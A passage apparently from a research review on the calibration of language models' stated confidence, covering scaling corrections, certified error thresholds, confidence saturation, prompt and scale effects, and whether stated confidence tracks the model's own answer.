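Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. Shen reduced it to 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached the search limit of T = 100. The published figures put five of those eight within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum ECE and the other three 1.5 to 3 points above it, although Shen describes all eight as within one point.

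Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a second parameter:

ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

In Platt scaling, a negative b can push the result below one half. With a = 0.1 and b = −1.5, a stated 90% becomes 22%. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations. Qwen2.5 14B was already well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, and each correction raised its ECE from 0.023 to 0.033.

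A weak model can have a low ECE after Platt scaling even if its stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 0.5B has an ECE of 0.022 after scaling, the second-lowest Platt-scaled result in the study, but its AUROC is 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. Its scaled confidences are close to 34%, its overall accuracy, and Platt scaling could not have changed how the answers rank by confidence.

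The corrections also had to be fitted to each model and question set, so a user can't rely on one that someone else fitted to a similar task. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Among the 14 combinations where temperature scaling worked, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each question set, and 0.072 with one for each model on each set.

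### When a model may answer alone

A company that accepts wrong answers up to 20% of the time could set a confidence threshold, use the model's answers above it without checking and send the rest to a person. Shen tested whether stated confidence could support such a rule with a statistical guarantee.

If a threshold keeps n of the 200 marked questions and k of those n answers are wrong, the observed error rate, k/n, could be low by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for this by using the true error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so Shen divided the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, certifying an error rate below 20% requires at least 27 kept answers, even if all are correct, since 0.8²⁷ is slightly less than 0.05/20, and certifying a rate below 10% requires at least 57.

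Only three of the 22 combinations earned a certificate at 20%:

| Model and questions | Error rate if it answers everything | Share it may answer alone | Error rate on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, both models would have met the 20% limit even if they had answered every question, and using their stated confidence barely changed the error rate. Stated confidence contributed much to only one certificate, the one for Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where the threshold cut errors by a third but sent more than half the questions to a person.

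No model received a certificate at an error limit of 10%, partly because there were few marked questions. A model with 16 errors in 200 answers has an observed error rate of 8%, but its Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 12%, even before correcting for trying several thresholds. A model can also fail to get a certificate when its error rate is below the limit. Gemma 3 12B received none at the 20% limit, although it got only 10.8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong.

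The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those used to choose the thresholds. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### The same models on harder questions

If stated confidence hardly changes, harder questions should make calibration much worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on several benchmarks. The hardest was MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The models had to give an option letter without writing out any working, then reply to a follow-up message with the probability that their answer was right.

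On MMLU-Pro, the models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they had assigned to their chosen letter. The models' internal computation therefore reflected some of the difficulty that their stated confidence did not. ECE was 0.09 to 0.50 for the token probabilities and 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence.

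Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gap by less than ten points for four of the models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap fell from 60 points to 32. That figure comes from only one wording of the questions, because the model gave too few readable numbers with the others. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better.

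Shen tested two of the same models on easier questions. Comparing the results shows how much a model's calibration depends on what it is answering:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 88% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| | TruthfulQA | 69% | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 26% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 73% | 0.22 | 0.95 |
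| | TruthfulQA | 41% | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 16% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The last column approximates a model's average stated confidence when the model is overconfident throughout. Each model's value hardly changes between the two studies, although they used different prompts and numerical precision. Qwen2.5 7B is nearly perfectly calibrated on grade-school science but off by 67 points on MMLU-Pro, because its accuracy is 62 points lower there and its stated confidence is about the same.

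*CaliDist* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.186 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, over five standard benchmarks, with individual values from 0.106 to 0.273. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured 0.608 for the same model on MMLU-Pro. An ECE for a 4-billion-parameter model therefore means little unless the reader knows how difficult the questions were.

### Confidence in being able to answer

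A model can also state its confidence before it answers, which measures something different. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, showed models a question and asked how likely they were to answer it correctly. They then sampled 100 answers to that question and counted how many were right. If μᵢ is the share of right answers to question i and sᵢ is the stated probability, the score is

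Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − μᵢ)²

The target here is the model's ability on the question, whereas the other studies use the correctness of one answer. If a model gets a question right in half of its attempts, stating 50% reports its ability perfectly and scores 0. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.25, whether the next answer was right or wrong. Scores on this measure are therefore lower than ordinary Brier scores, by an amount that depends on how often the model's answers vary between right and wrong. The model states its confidence before it answers, so the number can't come from checking an answer. It could reflect how hard the question looks or information the model has about its own ability.

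The study compared Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each cell shows the Brier score, with accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.272 (49%) | 0.246 (60%) | 0.120 (65%) |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.274 (2%) | 0.467 (3%) | 0.189 (4%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.044 (93%) | 0.046 (94%) | 0.025 (96%) |
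| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.063 (90%) | 0.098 (83%) | 0.019 (96%) |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 0.213 (47%) | 0.409 (21%) | 0.058 (69%) |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.156 (70%) | 0.126 (79%) | 0.080 (84%) |
| GPQA (hard science exams) | 0.267 (44%) | 0.272 (50%) | 0.107 (67%) |

The 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, had the best score on all seven sets and never did worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 would have. Qwen3 8B did worse than random numbers on three sets (SimpleQA, AIME and GPQA), and Olmo 3 7B did so on GPQA.

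A stricter baseline than random numbers is a model that always states its own average accuracy, μ̄, which scores at most μ̄ × (1 − μ̄). On TriviaQA, this baseline scores at most 0.25 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.24 for Qwen3 8B, so both models would have done better by stating their average accuracy every time. For gpt-oss-20b, the published results imply that the baseline would have scored about 0.16. The model scored 0.120, so its stated confidence contains information about which questions it can answer.

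All three models scored much worse on SimpleQA than they would have by always stating their average accuracy, which would have given a Brier score below 0.04. The typical error in stated confidence, measured as the square root of the Brier score, was 68 points for Qwen3 8B, 52 for Olmo 3 7B and 43 for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy can't explain these differences, because it was between 2% and 4% for all three models.

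Size isn't the obvious explanation either, since Olmo 3 7B is slightly smaller than Qwen3 8B but did better. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses under 4 billion of its parameters per token. It is also a reasoning model, while Qwen3 8B ran with its reasoning mode off.

### Models on both sides of 70 billion parameters

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, using one prompt and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The models reasoned briefly about each question, then gave an answer and a numerical confidence. Larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC.

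Alibaba's Qwen3 family offers the most informative comparison, because its models had similar training. Stated confidence from the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters was often close to random guessing. The 14- and 32-billion versions did consistently better than the smaller ones, but the gains levelled off with size, and the 8-billion version was already competitive.

Tao and colleagues also found that a more accurate model could give less reliable confidence estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more accurate than Qwen3-235B-A22B, but its confidence was poorly calibrated and less reliable than Qwen's.

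A small model can get a good score by accident. In one study, another language model judged how uncertain each reply sounded from words such as "probably", and some small models had surprisingly high AUROCs. Small models often ignored the instructions about format, and the judge tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the format failures helped separate wrong answers from right ones.

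The best evidence that stated confidence changes sharply with model size comes from *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), which compared versions of one model with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. The 7- and 13-billion versions stated an average confidence of about 99% on both tasks, while the 70-billion version tended to be underconfident. So the stated confidence itself differed, in addition to any difference in accuracy. But the paper tested no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the change could occur anywhere in that range, and the evidence for it comes from only one family.

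*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a contrary result, in which Llama 3 8B did much better than Llama 3 70B. But the models in that study predicted how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, so the result is more about the models' knowledge of expert opinion than their confidence in their own answers.

Leading commercial models don't all state their confidence well, so greater scale does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but several models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite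 scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The developers don't publish their models' sizes, so the results can't show the size above which models become well calibrated.

### Separating size from accuracy

To find out what size contributes, one can compare models of different sizes that are about equally accurate on the same questions. Shen's results contain a few such groups:

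| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 |

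Among models with equal accuracy, the largest model in both TruthfulQA groups is the worst calibrated but has the highest AUROC. In the ARC-Challenge pair, the larger model has the lower ECE but not the higher AUROC. The models in each group come from different families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size, but any such effect on calibration is much smaller than the effect of accuracy.

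*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives results for three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, before any training to improve their confidence. At 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 27%, 43% and 44%, and AUROC was 0.69, 0.64 and 0.64. These single runs show no gain in discrimination from size, but they don't settle the question. The 1.7B result also contrasts with the near-random results that Tao and colleagues found for Qwen3 1.7B on MMLU-Pro, so the stated confidence of a model this small can be fairly informative on one kind of question and almost uninformative on another.

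None of these comparisons shows a threshold at 70 billion parameters. Below about 2 billion, stated confidence is often close to random. Above that it tends to improve gradually and unevenly, and much of the apparent improvement comes from accuracy rising toward stated confidence that was already high. A direct test of the cutoff would compare the stated confidence of two models from the same family, one with perhaps 30 billion parameters and one with 100 billion, on questions that both get right equally often.

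## How the prompt and the scale change the number

A model's stated confidence may carry no information because the model can't assess its answers, or because the request was poor and a different prompt or scale would get a more useful number from the same model.

### Seven models near the top of the scale

Researchers use "saturation" to mean that nearly all of a model's stated confidences are at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, April 2026) measured it in seven models from four families. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis rules before collecting the data. Each model got 524 TriviaQA questions with the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

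On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95% or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Cacioli had predicted only that the average would exceed 60%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a confidence below 50% in more than 500 replies each. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the few lower confidences were somewhat more common on wrong answers.

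The seven models' average confidence in their answers to a question correlated with the question's difficulty at 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the models have information about individual questions that is lost when they state a number. But the average is calculated from the stated numbers, so those numbers contain some of the information. It may only indicate which questions are hard, as with model C in the earlier example.

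One of the seven, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a reasoning model, and its stated confidence tended to be lower after longer reasoning. The correlation was −0.41 over 409 replies, and −0.36 after Cacioli controlled for question difficulty. One explanation is that the reasoning text itself interferes with the confidence the model states afterward. A simpler one is that harder questions take more words to reason through and warrant less confidence. Controlling for difficulty doesn't rule this out, because a question of average difficulty can still be hard for this model.

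### A verdict that depends on the cut point

Cacioli also classed all seven models as "Invalid", using a screen modelled on those in clinical psychology. Personality questionnaires include checks for people who answer "true" to everything, because their scores reveal little else about them. Similarly, a language model's stated confidence reveals little if it is high for every answer.

Anyone using the screen first picks a cut point and counts every confidence at or above it as high. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, gets 120 right, and writes only three different numbers:

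| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 12 |
| 95% | 74 | 48 |
| 80% | 6 | 20 |

With a cut point of 95, these replies give the following 2×2 table:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 114 | 60 |
| Low confidence | 6 | 20 |

L is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, here 60/80 = 0.75, and Fp is the share of right answers given with low confidence, here 6/120 = 0.05. The model is Invalid if L is at least 0.95 or Fp is at least 0.50, as long as there are enough answers to make a fluke unlikely. It is also Invalid if low confidence is clearly more common among right answers than among wrong ones. To be Valid, it needs low confidence to be clearly more common among wrong answers. A model that is neither Invalid nor Valid is Indeterminate.

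Moving the cut point changes the verdict on the same 200 replies:

| Cut point | L | Fp | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Invalid |
| 95 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Valid |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.67 | Invalid |

With a cut point of 50, every answer counts as high-confidence, so none is flagged as a likely error. With a cut point of 100, a user who kept only the high-confidence answers would discard two-thirds of the correct ones. AUROC doesn't use a cut point, and it is 0.65 in all three cases.

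These rules are from *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected version of the screen dated November 2026. It covers both large and small models. Its data come from 33 models on up to 1,500 exam questions from MMLU, 20 models on a second MMLU sample, and the replies that Yang, Tsai and Yamada published for their eleven models on ten question sets.

| Cut point | 33 models | 20 models | 110 combinations from Yang, Tsai and Yamada |
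|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 Invalid | 9 Invalid, 7 Indeterminate | 94 Invalid |
| 90 to 95 | 28 or 29 Valid | 14 or 15 Valid | About half Valid |

Stated confidence also saturates in commercial models. The group of 20 included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at most four of them passed at 50. In the group of 33, the median model stated 90% or more for 91% of the questions.

This makes the April verdict much weaker. That study used only a cut point of 50 and an older rule that failed any model with more than 95% of its confidences on one side. The corrected screen treats that pattern only as a warning. L was at least 0.949 for all seven models in April, so most of them would probably still fail at 50, but most large models fail there too. The April paper gives no verdicts at 90 or 95, where some of the seven might pass. Its counts and AUROCs still hold because they don't depend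 on the screen.

Some small models do badly wherever the cut point is. Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B never passed, with AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.528, and the 1B model stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the MMLU questions. Qwen 1.5 7B used at most six distinct values on any of the ten question sets, and its AUROC averaged 0.501. A model can also pass with an AUROC near chance. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at a cut point of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, close to the 0.509 that Shen found for it on grade-school science.

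The prompt also made a large difference. Yang, Tsai and Yamada tested 17 prompts, ranging from simple to elaborate. With a cut point of 90, the share of Invalid combinations in their data ranged from 19% to 60% depending on the prompt.

Cacioli changed several of the screen's rules after seeing these data and hasn't yet tested the new ones on fresh data, so the verdicts describe how these models behaved but don't establish that the screen works. The April study cited evidence that Invalid models are worse at selecting which answers to keep. Cacioli has since withdrawn that claim because the test of it used the same questions and replies as the screen.

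### Replies that don't fit the format

The most dramatic result that Cacioli withdrew was that the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 seemed more confident when it was wrong. The model had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the test software recorded most or all of these as confident answers by default, then scored them as errors. In the MMLU data, a parser filled in 50 when it couldn't find a confidence in a reply from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This happened for 980 of 1,500 questions, so those values didn't measure the model's confidence.

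Leaving out unreadable replies can also bias a result. In the April study, 18.8% of the replies with right answers had no readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of those with wrong answers. Leaving these replies out therefore made the models look less accurate than they were.

The worst format failure in that study came from an attempt to avoid saturation. Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and expected at least two of the models to pass the screen as a result. None did, and most of them stopped answering the questions:

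| Model | Readable replies out of 524 | Accuracy in those replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 523 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 521 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 504 | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 523 | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 503 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71 | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161 | 65.2% |

The first five had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly when asked for a percentage. Their accuracy probably collapsed more because of the prompt's wording than because of the categories. The prompt included an instruction to rate "how likely the answer above is to be correct", but it contained no answer and no instruction to give one. A model that followed it literally would write only a category, which would count as wrong. The two models with higher accuracy mostly produced replies that didn't fit the format.

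Confidence categories can work when the model has an answer to rate. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B an answer it had given earlier and asked for a confidence category. The model used both ends of the scale, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, mainly on trivia questions. It is three times the size of the largest model in the April study, so its size may have contributed to the better result along with the prompt. But size doesn't fully explain the result either. In Cacioli's MMLU data, the same model stated its confidence as a number and had an AUROC of only 0.566, although the questions were different.

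### The digits behind a written 95

Even when the format works, models use very few of the available numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether 872 film reviews were positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values, and it stated 95% in more than half of its replies. On three other classification tasks, it used eleven or twelve values.

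Because the model states so few distinct confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the model's answers. To reach 98%, the user had to reject 39.7%, because many answers shared the next confidence value and had to be rejected together.

A model that writes "95" has also given some probability to other digits. It might have come close to writing 85 or 90. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average over the digits that the model could have written:

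ĉ = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose a model writes 95 beside two answers. Both times, the second digit is a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. For one answer, the first digit is a 9 with probability 0.98 and an 8 with probability 0.02, which gives a weighted confidence of 89.8 + 4 = 93.8. For the other, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the result is 87 + 4 = 91. The written numbers are the same, but the second answer has a lower weighted confidence.

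The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. It works only if the model writes each digit as a separate token. On the film reviews, it raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. A user who wanted 98% accuracy now had to reject only 28.1% of the answers.

However, average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. More than half of the film-review answers had been tied at 95%, so AUROC could have risen a lot if the finer numbers had separated the right answers from the wrong ones. For this model and these tasks, the written number seems to be a rounded version of a finer one, but the rounding lost little information about which answers were right. The much better result at 98% accuracy is also partly due to the choice of target, since the written numbers had already reached 97.9% with fewer rejections.

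The method needs access to token probabilities, and people often ask for a stated confidence to avoid needing it. Someone with that access could use the probability of the answer itself, but it did worse in this test, with an AUROC of 0.623. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which of the two signals looks better can depend on how the comparison is measured.

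Neither small size nor a lack of reasoning explains why models use so few confidence values. On average, the five most common values covered 92% of the confidences Qwen3-32B stated and 96% of those Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated. Merdjanovska and colleagues report in their appendices that the shares were still 89% and 90%, respectively, with reasoning switched on.

### Changing the scale

If models simply favour certain numbers, changing the scale should change their behaviour. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested this with six models, four of them open-weight. The smallest was a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. On a scale from 0 to 100, three numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's stated confidences. Qwen3 30B gave a confidence of 100 for 56% of its answers, and about 71% of those answers were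 right.

The models were then told to use a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all. A model using this scale correctly should have lowered its confidence toward 60 on uncertain answers. All six models stayed close to 100, and the middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's confidence ratings spanned little more than one point.

On unusual scales, the preference for round numbers weakened but persisted, and more replies fell outside the permitted range. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 available numbers (19%) are multiples of five. Qwen3 30B chose one of them 68% of the time, down from 95% on the scale from 0 to 100, and 21% of its replies were clearly out of range. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 58% of the time, and 9% of its replies were out of range.

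A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Dai and Wang measured discrimination with meta-d′, which comes from the psychology of perception. They calculated it from the same two rates as Cacioli's screen:

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(1 − Fp) − Φ⁻¹(L)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The result is 0 when high confidence is equally common for right and wrong answers, and it grows as the gap between those two proportions widens. Changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the result from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3 30B, and from 1.40 to 1.48 for Llama 3 8B, which was added for this comparison. All the other models improved too.

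Part of this gain could come from the measurement. Dai and Wang counted a confidence as high if it was above 90% of the scale, or above 95% in a second version. On a scale from 0 to 20, only 20 is above 95%, whereas on a scale from 0 to 100, 96 to 100 all are. Changing the scale therefore moves the cut point slightly, which can change the result even if the model's judgement is no better. Calibration also improved slightly, with ECE falling from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3 30B.

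### No signal, or a habit of writing high numbers

Saturation alone doesn't show whether a model lacks information about the correctness of its answers or expresses that information badly. In Dai and Wang's tests, 94% of GPT-5.2's confidences were multiples of five and three numbers covered 85% of them, yet they were informative, with an AUROC of 0.88. Gemma 3 1B's confidences also cluster on a few high numbers, but their AUROC in Cacioli's data was at chance.

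There is strong evidence that models give high numbers out of habit. Models of every size do it, even on confidence scales where it makes no sense and even when they reason first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit on mathematics problems. Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they gave high numbers to wrong answers too.

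Wang and colleagues also found that the habit is hard to train away. Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring replies more likely. They show that it changes the probability of a number in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so a number the model almost never writes barely becomes more likely, even if it would have scored well. When they rewarded Qwen3 8B for accurate confidence, its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't rise and it kept using only a few values. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

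These results don't show that a model that habitually writes 95 has a better estimate of whether its answer is right. Training that never tries low numbers would fail in the same way whether or not the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Digit weighting tests this more directly, because it bypasses the habit of writing 95 while keeping the model, prompt and answers the same. In Qwen3-32B, it gave very little extra information about which answers were right. This is evidence against a much better judgement being hidden in the digits, though the model could still hold information that doesn't affect them.

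Asking a model for a decision instead of a number may also change how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Cacioli's corrected study, 20 models answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Gemma 3 1B withdrew 41% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, which is a weak signal, but its percentages on MMLU had contained none. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, withdrew 95% of its right answers, which made its decisions useless as a filter, although its percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Across the 20 models, performance on the two kinds of request was almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07. The two tests used different questions, so the form of the request may not be the only cause.

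A single prompt is therefore poor evidence that a small model cannot judge its answers. But for the weakest models, no change of prompt or scale in these studies produced more than a weak signal, so a bad prompt does not fully explain their results. Gemma 3 4B failed Cacioli's screen at every cut point, yet *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that fine-tuning made the same model's numbers informative, after a first, preregistered attempt had failed.

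## Whether the number depends on the model's own answer

A stated confidence is supposed to be about one particular answer, so it should change when the answer's meaning changes but not when only the wording does. Researchers can test both by editing the text that a model reads before it writes its number.

### Confidence in answers that can't all be right

A model can state high confidence in two answers that cannot both be true. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model states 90% confidence that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked about 1990 instead, 90% confidence in that too. They use the example to illustrate what they call suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model answers A with 100% confidence and, on a second attempt at the same question, B with 95%.

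If at most one of k answers can be right, coherent confidences obey

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ 1.

A model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers should total no more than 100%, and anyone can check this without knowing the right answer. A model that gives 90% to every answer it is shown totals 180% with two answers and 360% with four.

The number can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested chat models on answers presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's. The models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own, and their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. Because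 the answers were the same in both cases, their plausibility can't explain the gap.

### Two answers, nearly the same confidence

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that small models are overconfident mainly because the confidence they state does not depend on their own answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible confidence values. For TriviaQA, they sampled up to 30 answers per question from the model, and for the multiple-choice sets MMLU and LogiQA, they used the four options.

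They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the model's probabilities over confidence values after two different answers, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M).

The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap. For both models, the values clustered near zero on all three sets, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues treat two distributions as similar if the result is 0.1 or less.

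Confidence can change somewhat within that threshold. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. After one answer, it gives 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. After another, it gives 9 a probability of 0.4 and 8 a probability of 0.6. The divergence is 0.086, which counts as similar, although the most likely digit has changed from 9 to 8. Even with divergences this small, the model could rank right answers above wrong ones if the right answers always got slightly higher confidence. A low divergence on TriviaQA is also appropriate when two sampled answers are different spellings of the same name.

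The models did not rank their answers well. With a plain request for confidence, AUROC for these two models and Mistral 7B was between 0.50 and 0.56 on every question set. An explicit instruction to take the answer into account raised AUROC by at most 0.035 and lowered it in four of the nine cases. The lack of such an instruction therefore does not alone explain why the models' stated confidence did not depend on their answers.

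Seo and colleagues then replaced the answer with the same number of padding tokens, which carry no content. Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and Mistral 7B on LogiQA still put most of their probability on high confidence, even though there was no answer to be confident in. However, padding in the middle of a prompt is an unusual input, so this result may not show how the models treat real answers.

Attention weights govern how much a model draws on each earlier token. When producing its confidence, each model attended less to the answer than to the question. These weights show where information could have come from, but not whether it changed the number. Better evidence for the diagnosis comes from training the models to tell right answers from wrong ones. Afterward, masking the answer made their confidence fall sharply, and calibration on ordinary answers improved. The training also directly taught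 the models to use low numbers, so greater attention to the answer may not explain all of the improvement.

### Right answers against plausible wrong ones

The claim that confidence is nearly independent of the answer is too strong. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang gave answers they had chosen themselves to five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ, a set of science questions. Each model read the question and the supplied answer, with no hint of where the answer came from, and wrote only a probability.

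When the supplied answer belonged to a different question altogether, average confidence was only 0.18. The models were therefore reading the answer and could reject an absurd one. They did much less well with ordinary mistakes:

| Supplied answers to the same question | Gap in average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard form of the correct answer, against another correct form (TriviaQA only) | 0.114 |
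| Correct answer, against another model's wrong answer that is also a wrong option in the benchmark | 0.083 |
| Correct answer, against another model's wrong answer | 0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer, against another model's wrong answer | 0.044 |
| The model's own wrong answer, against the correct answer | 0.008, about equal |

On TriviaQA, replacing the standard form of a correct answer with another accepted form changed the models' confidence by twice the average difference in confidence between a correct answer and another model's wrong one. Familiar wording seems to raise confidence, since the models' own correct answers matched the standard form 77% of the time and the alternative form 18% of the time.

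This experiment also holds the difficulty of the question fixed, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. The correct answer got less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%, which leaves 32% in which it got more. Counting ties as half, the AUROC within questions is

0.32 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.55.

The same five models had an average ordinary AUROC of 0.70 for their own answers to all the questions. Much of that higher figure probably comes from differences between questions, as it did for model C in the earlier example. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a pair exists only if another model got the question wrong. The pairs therefore include a larger share of hard questions, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question can't distinguish the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

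The 3-billion-parameter model in *Wired for Overconfidence* behaved similarly. When its wrong answer was replaced, its confidence fell by a comparable amount whether the new answer was the correct one or another plausible wrong one, so the drop depended on the answer no longer being the model's own.

### Ten answers to every question

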